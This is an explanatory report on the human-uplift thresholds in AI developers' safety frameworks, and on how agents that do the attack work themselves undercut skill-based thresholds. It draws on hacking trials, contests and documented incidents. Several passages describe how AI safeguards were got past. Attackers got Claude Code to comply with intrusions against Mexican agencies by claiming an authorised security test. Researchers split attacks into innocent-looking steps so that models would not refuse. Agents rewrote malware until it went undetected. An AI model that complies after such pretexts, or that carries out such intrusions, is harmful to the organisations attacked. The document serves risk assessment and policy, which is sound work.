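# Human-uplift thresholds when AI agents supply the operator's skill

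## What is a human-uplift threshold, and what does it assume about the user?

A human-uplift threshold is a criterion that an AI developer sets in advance to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model meets the criterion if it would significantly raise the chance that people of a stated skill level, usually those without specialist training, succeed in causing serious harm. The harms considered are mostly attacks with biological or chemical weapons and, in some policies, large cyberattacks.

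These lines are a type of capability threshold, which developers set out in public policies under names such as "frontier safety framework" or "responsible scaling policy". According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, METR itself introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with one. It describes the logic these policies should follow as "if-then": if a measured sign of danger reaches a set level, protective measures must reach a matching level, and if the developer cannot manage that, it pauses. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to supply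 one. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, partly because so many thresholds rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. The company may not release a model with High capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At the Critical level, safeguards must also be in place during development, and development halts until OpenAI has worked out which safeguards would be sufficient.

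A developer can act before it is sure that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that operates software tools for its user, as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so it paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

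In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of Claude, attaches protections to its main weapons threshold, including classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways round the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. Early versions of the policy went further and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, on the grounds that one developer's pause might hand the lead to less careful ones.

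### How uplift is calculated

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with a model, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is the set of tools that the person would have without the model: the internet, say, or the AI models of an earlier year. In symbols,

uplift = (success rate of people with the model) − (success rate of similar people with the baseline tools).

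Suppose 2 of 100 people complete a task using a search engine, and 15 of 100 similar people complete it using the model as well. The uplift is 13 percentage points. The model also multiplied the success rate by 7.5, but ratios are unstable when the baseline rate is close to zero, as it usually is for novices on hard tasks. One more success in the search-engine group would cut the ratio from 7.5 to 5, but the difference only from 13 points to 12.

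The two groups must be similar because, if the keener or better-trained people get the model, the subtraction measures them as well as the model. The cleanest way to prevent this is a randomised trial. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports one commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted hacking challenges to test how access to AI affected lower-skilled attackers. Nobody can run the equivalent trial with a real weapon, so developers base their judgement on a mix of question sets, sessions in which specialists probe the model, and trials on harmless stand-in tasks. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of such evidence is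 enough.

Measured uplift depends on which year's tools serve as the baseline. Suppose each new generation of models adds 5 percentage points to novices' success rate. If each model is compared with whatever is already on the market, the measured uplift stays at 5 points even as the absolute danger grows. If the baseline is fixed at a particular year, the uplift rises to 5, 10, 15 points and so on. The Frontier Model Forum gives this "shifting goalpost" problem as the reason for fixing a year, but adds that a fixed year may prove too rigid as the world around the model changes.

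The other choice is how much uplift counts. Every company describes the amount as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and none gives a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI's High threshold leaves it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The complaint is fair, because both readings fit the text.

### Why skill became the main variable

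Causing mass harm takes intent, money, materials and time as well as skill. Developers could have built their thresholds around any of these, but they mostly chose skill because novices outnumber experts. An expert here is a person who could do most of the harmful task without AI, and a novice is a person without specialist training in the harmful field. If lack of skill stops most people who wish to do harm, then a tool that supplies skill enlarges the pool of capable attackers far more than a tool that makes existing experts a little better.

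Suppose 10 experts and 1,000 novices attempt the hypothetical task, and the model raises the experts' success rate from 60% to 70% and the novices' from 2% to 15%. The uplift per person is similar, at 10 and 13 percentage points, but the model adds one success among the experts and 130 among the novices.

The official texts rely on similar reasoning. OpenAI describes the danger at its High level as a significant rise in the likelihood and frequency of terror attacks with known biological or chemical agents, so its concern is how many people can attempt them. Anthropic, writing about entirely new kinds of weapon, calls scarce human expertise "currently the primary barrier" and estimates that there are perhaps hundreds of relevant world-leading specialists.

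Anthropic and OpenAI both define their thresholds around an attacker who has motive and means but lacks skill, so that whatever the model adds will show up as skill. In its policy as of May 2025, Anthropic told assessors to imagine attackers with funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialised expertise at the outset. OpenAI's comparison person has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This is a sensible way to isolate one factor, but it assumes that skill is the limiting factor. The Frontier Model Forum hedged on that assumption, noting that information alone may not get anyone a laboratory or dangerous materials, so crossing the threshold should mainly prompt closer assessment and further safeguards.

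### The wordings, and whether they still stand

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry covers a model that gives "novice" actors enough "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means relative to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. A chemistry graduate would qualify, but a shop assistant who left school at sixteen probably would not. Fortune (2025) described the company's concern differently, as being about people "with little to no scientific expertise".

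The wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI repeats it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law. The wording may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that the company considered the Preparedness Framework a poor fit for the systems it now builds. (In that breach, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during testing.) Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described the same announcement more mildly, as a plan to "evolve" the framework. OpenAI has continued to use the framework since then. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from October 30, still has a biological and chemical section under the heading of preparedness, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6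 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows that the company was still giving ratings on the old scale in November. The novice wording therefore appears to be in force, pending the rewrite.

Anthropic's equivalent threshold is in force in version 3.4 of its policy, effective July 8, 2026. It applies to AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate degrees in science or engineering, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic calls these weapons "non-novel" to distinguish them from new designs, which have a separate threshold based on replacing scarce specialists. Since 2025, Anthropic has removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the text, along with the explicit comparison with the online resources of 2023, but it has barely changed the skill level.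 Anthropic's (2026) list of its May changes includes the novel-weapons threshold but not the non-novel one.

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, does it differently. xAI (2025) made release depend on the model's behaviour: it had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For cyberattacks the company relied on outside assessments that put its models below a human professional. The framework that xAI (2026) brought into effect on June 30 refers to "risk tiers" without setting them out, and it contains no threshold for non-experts or for moderately skilled hackers. Skill comes up only where xAI describes the danger, in a remark that models working as agents reduce barriers for "less sophisticated actors".

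xAI is something of an exception. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum compared the biological thresholds of six member companies and found slight variations on one idea, which it named "non-expert uplift": does the model significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources? The table gives the six wordings in condensed form, as they stood that month.

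| Company | Person who receives the help | Form of the help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Expert-level, interactive instruction | Publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | Individuals or groups with basic science backgrounds | Significant assistance | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | Significant assistance with scientific protocols | None in the wording |
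| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Enough capability to succeed at complex workflows | Publicly available research and tools |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor, with a lower tier for people with a science education | Significantly lower barriers, or "meaningful uplift" | None in the wording |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful counterfactual assistance | Tools of 2021 |

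Google DeepMind's phrase refers more to resources than to skill, and Microsoft and OpenAI have additional tiers for help to experts. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta has since described its threat scenarios as distinguishing high-skill from low-skill actors. Still, the only point of full agreement was that developers should measure how much a model helps unskilled people.

### Telling, coaching and doing

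A model can help a person with a task in three ways. It can tell them what to do, as a manual does. It can coach them while they work, suggesting why a step failed and what to try next when they report a problem. Or it can do the work itself. A chatbot can tell and coach, but doing the work takes an agent, which is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The person is then only an operator, who gives the agent its goal and supervises it as much or as little as they choose. The agent takes over execution, which means carrying out the steps, as distinct from knowing what they are.

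The companies wrote their skill-based thresholds with AI that informs and coaches users in mind. The Frontier Model Forum described this help as "specialized knowledge, troubleshooting guidance, or procedural instruction", and Amazon calls it "instruction". OpenAI's examples for its novice tier are successful troubleshooting and information as good as a specialist would give in conversation. The tests have followed the same pattern. Those OpenAI lists for GPT-Rosalind-6 include questions on laboratory protocols, two sets of troubleshooting problems and a test of hazardous knowledge, although they also include several prediction tasks that resemble research more than teaching.

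Existing frameworks do consider the possibility that a model will do the work itself. The Frontier Model Forum's brief includes autonomous biological research among the signs that a model may have crossed the non-expert threshold. OpenAI defines capability thresholds as covering what a system might help someone do "or might be able to do on its own", and part of its Critical level for biology is a model that can complete the whole production cycle without human intervention. Read literally, the novice wording could also cover agents, since a person whose agent has made a weapon has in some sense had help making it. But OpenAI put full automation in biology at a higher level, alongside helping experts develop new weapons, which suggests it expected models to reach full automation well after they became good at teaching people.

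That order has not held in computing. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that models can work directly with code, terminals and networks, and so can replace skilled attackers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to attack them without step-by-step direction, given suitable tools and access.

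This is a problem for a skill-based threshold because uplift is calculated by subtracting the user's baseline success rate. In the hypothetical task above, novices succeed 2% of the time with a search engine and experts 60%. If both groups hand the task to an agent that succeeds 65% of the time whoever starts it, the novices' uplift is 63 points and the experts' is 5. The first figure looks like an enormous amount of help, but the novices have learned nothing and done almost nothing. It is the agent's own success rate minus the novices' small baseline. Asking whom the model helps makes sense for a tutor, because the result depends on what the pupil brings, but this agent gives anyone the same success rate, so "novice" no longer identifies a group that needs separate study.

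The usual evidence can then understate or overstate uplift. A trial in which novices question a chatbot may find little uplift from a model that would have completed the task as an agent. A model that scores very well on troubleshooting questions may perform poorly as an agent. Safeguards have a similar gap. xAI described filters that block information that could "accelerate user learning" about the critical steps towards a weapon, but an operator who delegates those steps doesn't need to learn them.

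All of this assumes that an agent's results do not depend on its operator, and how close real agents come to that is an empirical question. An expert may still pick better targets, notice when the agent has gone wrong, or rescue a run that a novice would abandon. In a laboratory, somebody also has to handle the materials, and some of that skill is learned by practice and hard to put into words. If these differences are large, the old categories keep much of their use even when the agent does most of the work, but if they are small, a threshold defined in terms of novices assesses the user when it should assess the agent.

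## What happened when agents took the hacking tests that people with chatbots mostly failed?

RAND, a nonprofit research institute, used the same set of hacking challenges in two studies, which together offer a starting point for judging how much an agent's success depends on its operator. In the first study, people worked on the challenges with or without a chatbot, and hardly anyone finished the harder ones. In the second, researchers gave the challenges to an agent, which solved them all.

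### People with chatbots

The first study is the randomised trial of 157 people that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned. The challenges followed the capture-the-flag format, a standard kind of security contest in which participants prove that they solved a challenge by submitting a short piece of secret text, the flag, hidden in a computer system. RAND arranged the challenges into three attack chains, some much harder than others, covering network operations, operating systems, and the discovery and use of software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit). Participants had eight hours. Their skill tiers ranged from novice to "technical", and some in the technical tier had a background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants worked with AI models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro), and the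 other half had no AI.

Access to AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished a chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. RAND considers this limited evidence that novices gain more, because most of its uplift estimates were statistically insignificant.

A gap as large as 18 points can still be weak evidence, as a rough calculation shows. If the participants had been split evenly by AI access and between two skill tiers, each of the four groups would have had about 39 people. Suppose 30% of the novices finished the chain without AI and 48% with it. The margin of error on the difference would be about 21 points either way, so the true effect could lie anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 40 points.

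On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI, so the measured uplift was close to zero however much the AI helped along the way. The completion rate would be the same whether the AI was useless or took people two thirds of the way before they got stuck.

RAND looked at progress within the chains and found that novices gained most on the opening questions. It calls this "onboarding" uplift: the AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. "Execution" uplift would have been a boost on every task in the chain. So the chatbots of 2025 mainly helped beginners start, but few of them reached the end. An agent should change execution uplift most, since it carries out the later steps itself.

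Two details suggest the trial may have understated what the models could do. Among people who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were also not statistically significant, but if AI enabled some slower people to finish, their times would have made the AI group's average slower. Half of the people with AI also met refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages to get past them.

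Che, Poveda and colleagues also tested models from mid-2025 in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, but they counted the steps that people completed, so partial progress would show even if most people failed. ("Script kiddie" is slang for a low-skill attacker who relies on programs written by others.) They devised eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt and divided each into steps that look harmless individually. Experts checked that the steps were feasible. When the researchers gave the steps to ten models from four families, the models rarely refused, even when they had identified the safety concern in a separate evaluation, and most wrote functionally complete code.

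Then 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, either with code from the models or with the internet alone. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which compared results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a random person with the code would beat a random person without it, where 50% means no effect. Che and colleagues attribute the less conclusive result to having only eight tasks.

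They also report that weaker performers benefited most. Among people who worked both ways, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that improvement may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time, whatever tools they use.

A gain of one step is modest, and it fits RAND's finding that help rarely got people to the end. The finding about refusals may matter more for agents. The researchers had to understand each attack well enough to split it into innocent-looking pieces, and a novice with a chatbot would have to do the same. An agent can plan the steps itself, but it then has the whole goal, which gives it more reason to refuse.

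### The same challenges with an agent

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write and run programs. They used two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and their prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. Claude Code solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and model use cost less than US$20 in total. The only human help was a little supervision to work around programs that had stopped responding.

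RAND's participants had struggled with the same material for up to eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that "anyone who can install Claude Code" can now carry out attacks of this kind. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can break into many systems that lack current security updates, either now or very soon.

One model found the progress that a different model had already made on the target and built on it, saving time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a danger in its own right, because an agent might exploit a real system that its owners had not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. At least one solution therefore did not start from scratch, and its time and cost are somewhat lower than an independent attempt would have needed, though costs were so low that the difference hardly matters.

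The experiment shows that a product on public sale could do work that almost everyone in the trial had failed to do. It doesn't follow that novices can now do that work, because three things changed between the studies: the models were newer, an agent replaced the chatbots, and researchers replaced the participants.

### The newer model or the agent?

Leaving the operator aside, a full comparison would test old and new models, each as a chatbot and as an agent. RAND has results only for old models as chatbots and new models as agents. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) has the same gap. It compares an older version of the hacking tool PentestGPT, in which a person stays involved throughout, with a newer autonomous version running a different model, and it acknowledges that such comparisons describe "changes in capability rather than their cause".

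A university contest gives better evidence. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, hosted a 24-hour capture-the-flag event with 17 challenges written for it, so no model could have seen published solutions. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and received a chat assistant with three Claude models. The researchers also ran the same three models in four agent frameworks (software that lets a model plan and use tools), with up to three attempts at each challenge. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each combination solved.

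| Agent framework | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security firm's proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best combination would have come second among the human teams, after about four hours of running time and for less than $100. Since the models were the same, how they were used seems to have mattered.

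But the table also shows that a good framework helps a capable model much more than a weak one. Sonnet 4.5 solved between 3 and 12 challenges, depending on the framework, while Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, solved at most 3 with any framework. It is therefore probably impossible to credit part of the improvement at RAND to the newer models and the rest to the agent.

Judging from the chat logs, people may have done worse than the same models working alone because they often left out information that the model needed, whereas an agent reads the computer's output itself. Most participants had said that they would work with the assistant by trial and error, but under time pressure they commonly pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, the typical user ran it and returned the output within 23 seconds, and users rejected fewer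 than 1% of suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought that people had become little more than an interface between the AI and the computer.

The comparison is limited because the study did not randomly assign people to work with or without the assistant, the scoreboard included competitors outside the study, and 34 of the 41 participants were undergraduates. Professionals might have used the same assistant much better.

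### Could a novice have run it?

The prompts at RAND needed no knowledge of hacking, but the people who typed them were not novices. They worked at the institute that had run the trial and knew that the challenges had solutions. Someone also had to notice that a process had hung and step in. A beginner who sees nothing happening for ten minutes may not know whether the agent is working, stuck or finished. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical users may also find installation daunting, though they expect chatbots to help with that too. These obstacles are small compared with breaking into a computer, and a chatbot that is good at onboarding is well suited to removing them, but neither study measured how many novices would get past them.

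Tang and colleagues have some evidence about skill at directing an AI, as distinct from skill at hacking. Among participants who knew little about security but had more experience with AI, 64% reached middling or high scores and 91% completed more than one challenge. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85% completed one challenge or none. But the researchers measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so anyone who scored well on that measure had practised what the contest tested. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that knowing how to use AI makes up for much of a true beginner's missing expertise.

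Expert help still improved the results of a high-scoring agent. The developers of the proprietary agent retried the five challenges it had failed, watching its work and occasionally stepping in. They solved two more, which would have put the agent first on the scoreboard. In one of them, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program with a graphical window on a machine that had no display. A person with experience of that kind of problem told it to examine the program's code instead. A novice might have seen that the agent was stuck, but probably would not have known what to suggest.

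The largest comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 73% of the 120 teams using agents under human oversight completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The agent teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams across all participants, but 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best agent team solved 32.

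Agents may well help the unskilled most, but the contest results don't establish this. The contest ranked teams by their performance on the day, not their prior skill, and people chose whether to enter with an agent. A ratio also has to shrink near the top of a scale, because nobody can solve three times as many challenges as a team that has solved most of them. Hack The Box warns that entry-level users can lack the knowledge to check an AI's output and the skill to direct it. The company has an interest in saying this because it sells security training, but the warning fits what happened at the university contest.

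As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned novices to work with agents. The closest study is *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), which follows one newcomer to capture-the-flag who used an agent framework and compares their results with those of national contest entrants who didn't use one. The newcomer was a skilled IT professional, so the case suggests that agents can help people with a technical background but doesn't show whether they would help anyone else.

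### A trial that would settle it

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research relies too heavily on fixed sets of test questions and should measure uplift in people. For agents, a suitable trial would randomly assign novices to five groups: the internet alone, a 2025 model as a chatbot, the same model as an agent, a 2026 model as a chatbot, and the 2026 model as an agent. Comparing the two chatbot groups would show the effect of a better model, and comparing the chatbot and agent groups for the same model would show the effect of handing the work over to an agent.

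Two further groups would show how much the operator contributes. In one, experts would direct the 2026 agent. In the other, the agent would run unattended from a fixed one-line instruction. If the novices, the experts and the unattended agent all did equally well, the operator's skill would be irrelevant on those tasks. If the unattended agent did worse than the novices, even an untrained person would be contributing something, perhaps just by restarting it when it hung. The organisers could also install the software for half of the novices and have the rest install it themselves, which would show how much of an obstacle installation is.

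Such a trial could be small and still test the main claim. If novices succeed 5% of the time with the old chatbot and 80% of the time with the new agent, a dozen people in each group would very probably reveal the difference. Measuring how much expertise still adds would be harder. The organisers would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an 80% success rate among novices and a 95% rate among experts.

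### What capture-the-flag leaves out

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure success at capture-the-flag, which differs from a real attack in ways that favour the attacker. Participants know that every challenge has a solution. Nobody defends the target, and a clumsy attempt that would alert a real security team has no consequences. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) adds that popular evaluations use such challenges to test several skills at once, making it hard to tell which part of a real operation a model could help with.

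This test format is also becoming too easy for the best models. By May 2026 they had near-100% success on the longest tasks in one of AISI's test suites, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). When every model gets nearly everything right, a test can't show whether one is more dangerous than another. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, though these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

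AISI has tested agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a long attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 out of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. It did not draw a stronger conclusion because the range had no active defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

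The newest range, Zero Energy, is harder because its individual machines have automated protection and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The agents received only an objective and had to work out new techniques on the way, so this is stronger evidence than RAND's that an operator can contribute very little.

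AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, however, and a mistake in the set-up gave them more access at the start than intended. No person or AI was watching the network and responding. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and expects that a person steering the agent could improve the results. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's list of what a real attacker would still have to do, which includes getting into the network and avoiding or outpacing any security team.

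*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared agents with ten professionals at finding vulnerabilities in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. An agent named ARTEMIS made nine valid findings and came second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals. But 18% of its submissions were invalid, and the agents in general raised more false alarms than the people did. A novice, unable to sort the real findings from the false ones as an expert can, would have to trust the agent or try everything, and finding a vulnerability is only one part of an attack.

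The models look weaker at another part of hacking, staying unnoticed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate was 100% on challenges in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That is compatible with AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and nobody was guarding Zero Energy.

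The operator's experience may matter most in evading detection. Someone who has never worked with a security team has little idea what one looks for, so they cannot easily tell whether an agent is being careful or is about to be detected. Contests that score only captured flags will not show this difference between novices and experts, but records of real intrusions might.

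## What have low-skill attackers done with agents outside the laboratory?

Investigators have documented several attacks in which AI did much of the technical work, but they rarely have good evidence of what the attacker could have done without it. The best evidence concerns a Russian-speaking person or small group whose files Amazon's security researchers found on an unprotected server.

### Six hundred firewalls

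Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, this attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. FortiGate devices are firewalls, which control the traffic entering an organisation's network. The attacker looked for devices with management pages open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords, which worked where the owner had not required a second proof of identity. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the devices.

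The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which wrote programs and drew up attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. The attacker once gave a service the full layout of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked how to get further in. The attacker stole the complete database of login details at several organisations. They also targeted backup servers, as attackers commonly do before using ransomware to lock or destroy a victim's data and demand payment.

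AWS rated the attacker's own skill as "low-to-medium". They could run standard hacking tools and automate routine jobs. But when a victim's system differed from what the AI's plan assumed, they couldn't repair the failed attack or find another way in, and they usually moved on to an easier target. Their notes recorded repeated failures against systems with up-to-date software. AWS also found signs of unedited AI output in the attacker's programs, such as comments that merely repeated the name of the function below them. The programs broke down in unusual conditions.

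According to AWS, the AI planned the attack and wrote the code, and the person ran it. That is closer to the chatbot trial at RAND than to an agent working alone. In that trial, AI helped novices start tasks more than it helped them finish. An agent that read the error messages itself and tried again might have got past some of the obstacles that stopped this attacker.

The count of 600 devices doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows how many a similar person would have broken into without AI. Criminals were guessing passwords in bulk long before chatbots existed. AWS believes an operation of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of experienced investigators rather than a comparison with a baseline.

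### The Mexican government intrusions

In another campaign, an agent worked directly on the victims' systems. The security firm Gambit Security says an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government organisations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* gives Gambit's figures from the recovered logs. Claude ran 5,317 commands over 34 sessions in response to 1,088 prompts from the attacker, and accounted for about 75% of all commands run remotely. GPT-4.1 turned data from 305 servers into 2,597 reports. In Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, Gambit's chief strategy officer says the AI's reports specified what the operator should attack next and which passwords to use.

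These figures work out at about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session, so the operator must have checked in often. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, which analyses conversations that the same attackers left on an exposed server, likewise reports that the operators used the agent mainly as an assistant and interrupted to correct it when it went off course. They had it keep notes on each victim so that it could resume unfinished work. It frequently refused when a prompt identified the target as a government body, but after several attempts they got it to comply by claiming to be carrying out an authorised security test. At some well-defended organisations, the agent found no route further into the network and the attack failed.

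Correcting an agent takes some idea of what it should be doing, so these people may not have been novices at hacking. There is better evidence that they lacked specialist knowledge of industrial systems. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* uses more than 350 files to examine the intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area. The attackers were already in the utility's office network when Claude came across a server connected to industrial systems. Nobody had told Claude about such systems, but it identified the server as important, researched the manufacturer's documentation and tried unsuccessfully to guess the password. Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the industrial equipment.

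Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial systems, saw no sign that the attackers had meaningful knowledge of them. The agent had apparently supplied the expertise and even suggested the target. But someone who delegates the work has little chance to show what they know, so the absence of such knowledge from the files is only weak evidence that the person lacked it.

Other facts about the campaign are in dispute. Gambit's April report describes a single attacker, but according to VPN Central the firm earlier described a small group, probably fewer than five people. The state government of Jalisco and Mexico's electoral institute both denied that anyone had breached their systems, Dataconomy reports. Gambit also had a commercial interest in publicity, since it released its first findings alongside news of $61 million in funding, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s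 Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Trend Micro's analysis leaves little doubt that an agent did much of the work, but how well the attackers could have hacked without it remains unknown.

### Ransomware with nobody typing

In late June 2026, an agent carried out most of a ransomware attack by itself. The security firm Sysdig, which calls the attacker JadePuffer, says that nobody typed commands or directed individual steps once the attack was under way, according to Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026). The agent entered through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. It then stole passwords, spread to connected systems, encrypted and destroyed data, and delivered the ransom note. CyberScoop adds that the agent did not accomplish every step. Both accounts can be true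 if a person prepared the attack and then left the agent to run it.

The more an agent does alone, the less its actions reveal about the operator's ability. An expert could have built this agent, or a beginner could have obtained it from someone else. The only clue is that the agent wiped a database the victim's business relied on and demanded a ransom for it. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) describes this as a demand the victim could never satisfy. Extortion works only if victims believe that paying will help, so an experienced criminal might have stopped the agent from destroying the data. But the attacker may not have cared, and a skilled hacker can still supervise an agent badly.

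### Anthropic's extortion and ransomware cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a clearer case of an untrained person, a criminal with "only basic coding skills" who sold AI-generated ransomware. The AI replaced a programmer, but the seller still had to find buyers, and a buyer would have to get the program into somebody's network. A threshold based only on whether the AI's user can carry out an attack could miss this case, since the people who do the damage may never have used the AI.

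The same announcement describes a large-scale extortion operation that used Claude Code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, gives more detail about how later extortion crews worked. Anthropic suspects that these crews were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They gave an agent a general goal, such as retrieving certain data, and let it study the system, write programs and keep trying. Anthropic says that very often the operator may not have understood the system the agent was in. One crew took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work.

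The crews still picked the victims themselves, tricked employees over the phone into giving them access, and sold the data or used it for extortion. These tasks take skills that someone new to crime may not have, so a person can be a novice at hacking but an expert at the other tasks.

### What skilled attackers delegate

Experts also hand work to agents. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which China-linked spies used Claude Code against nearly 30 organisations. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing programs so that it could run them itself. It then moved from one stage of the attack to the next, deciding what to do and which data to collect. The attackers used their skill to build the "scaffolding", the software around the model that made this possible.

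A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report did something similar. Its agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if one could, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The operators stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. They knew enough to build a routine for evasion, which was a weak point for GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's tests.

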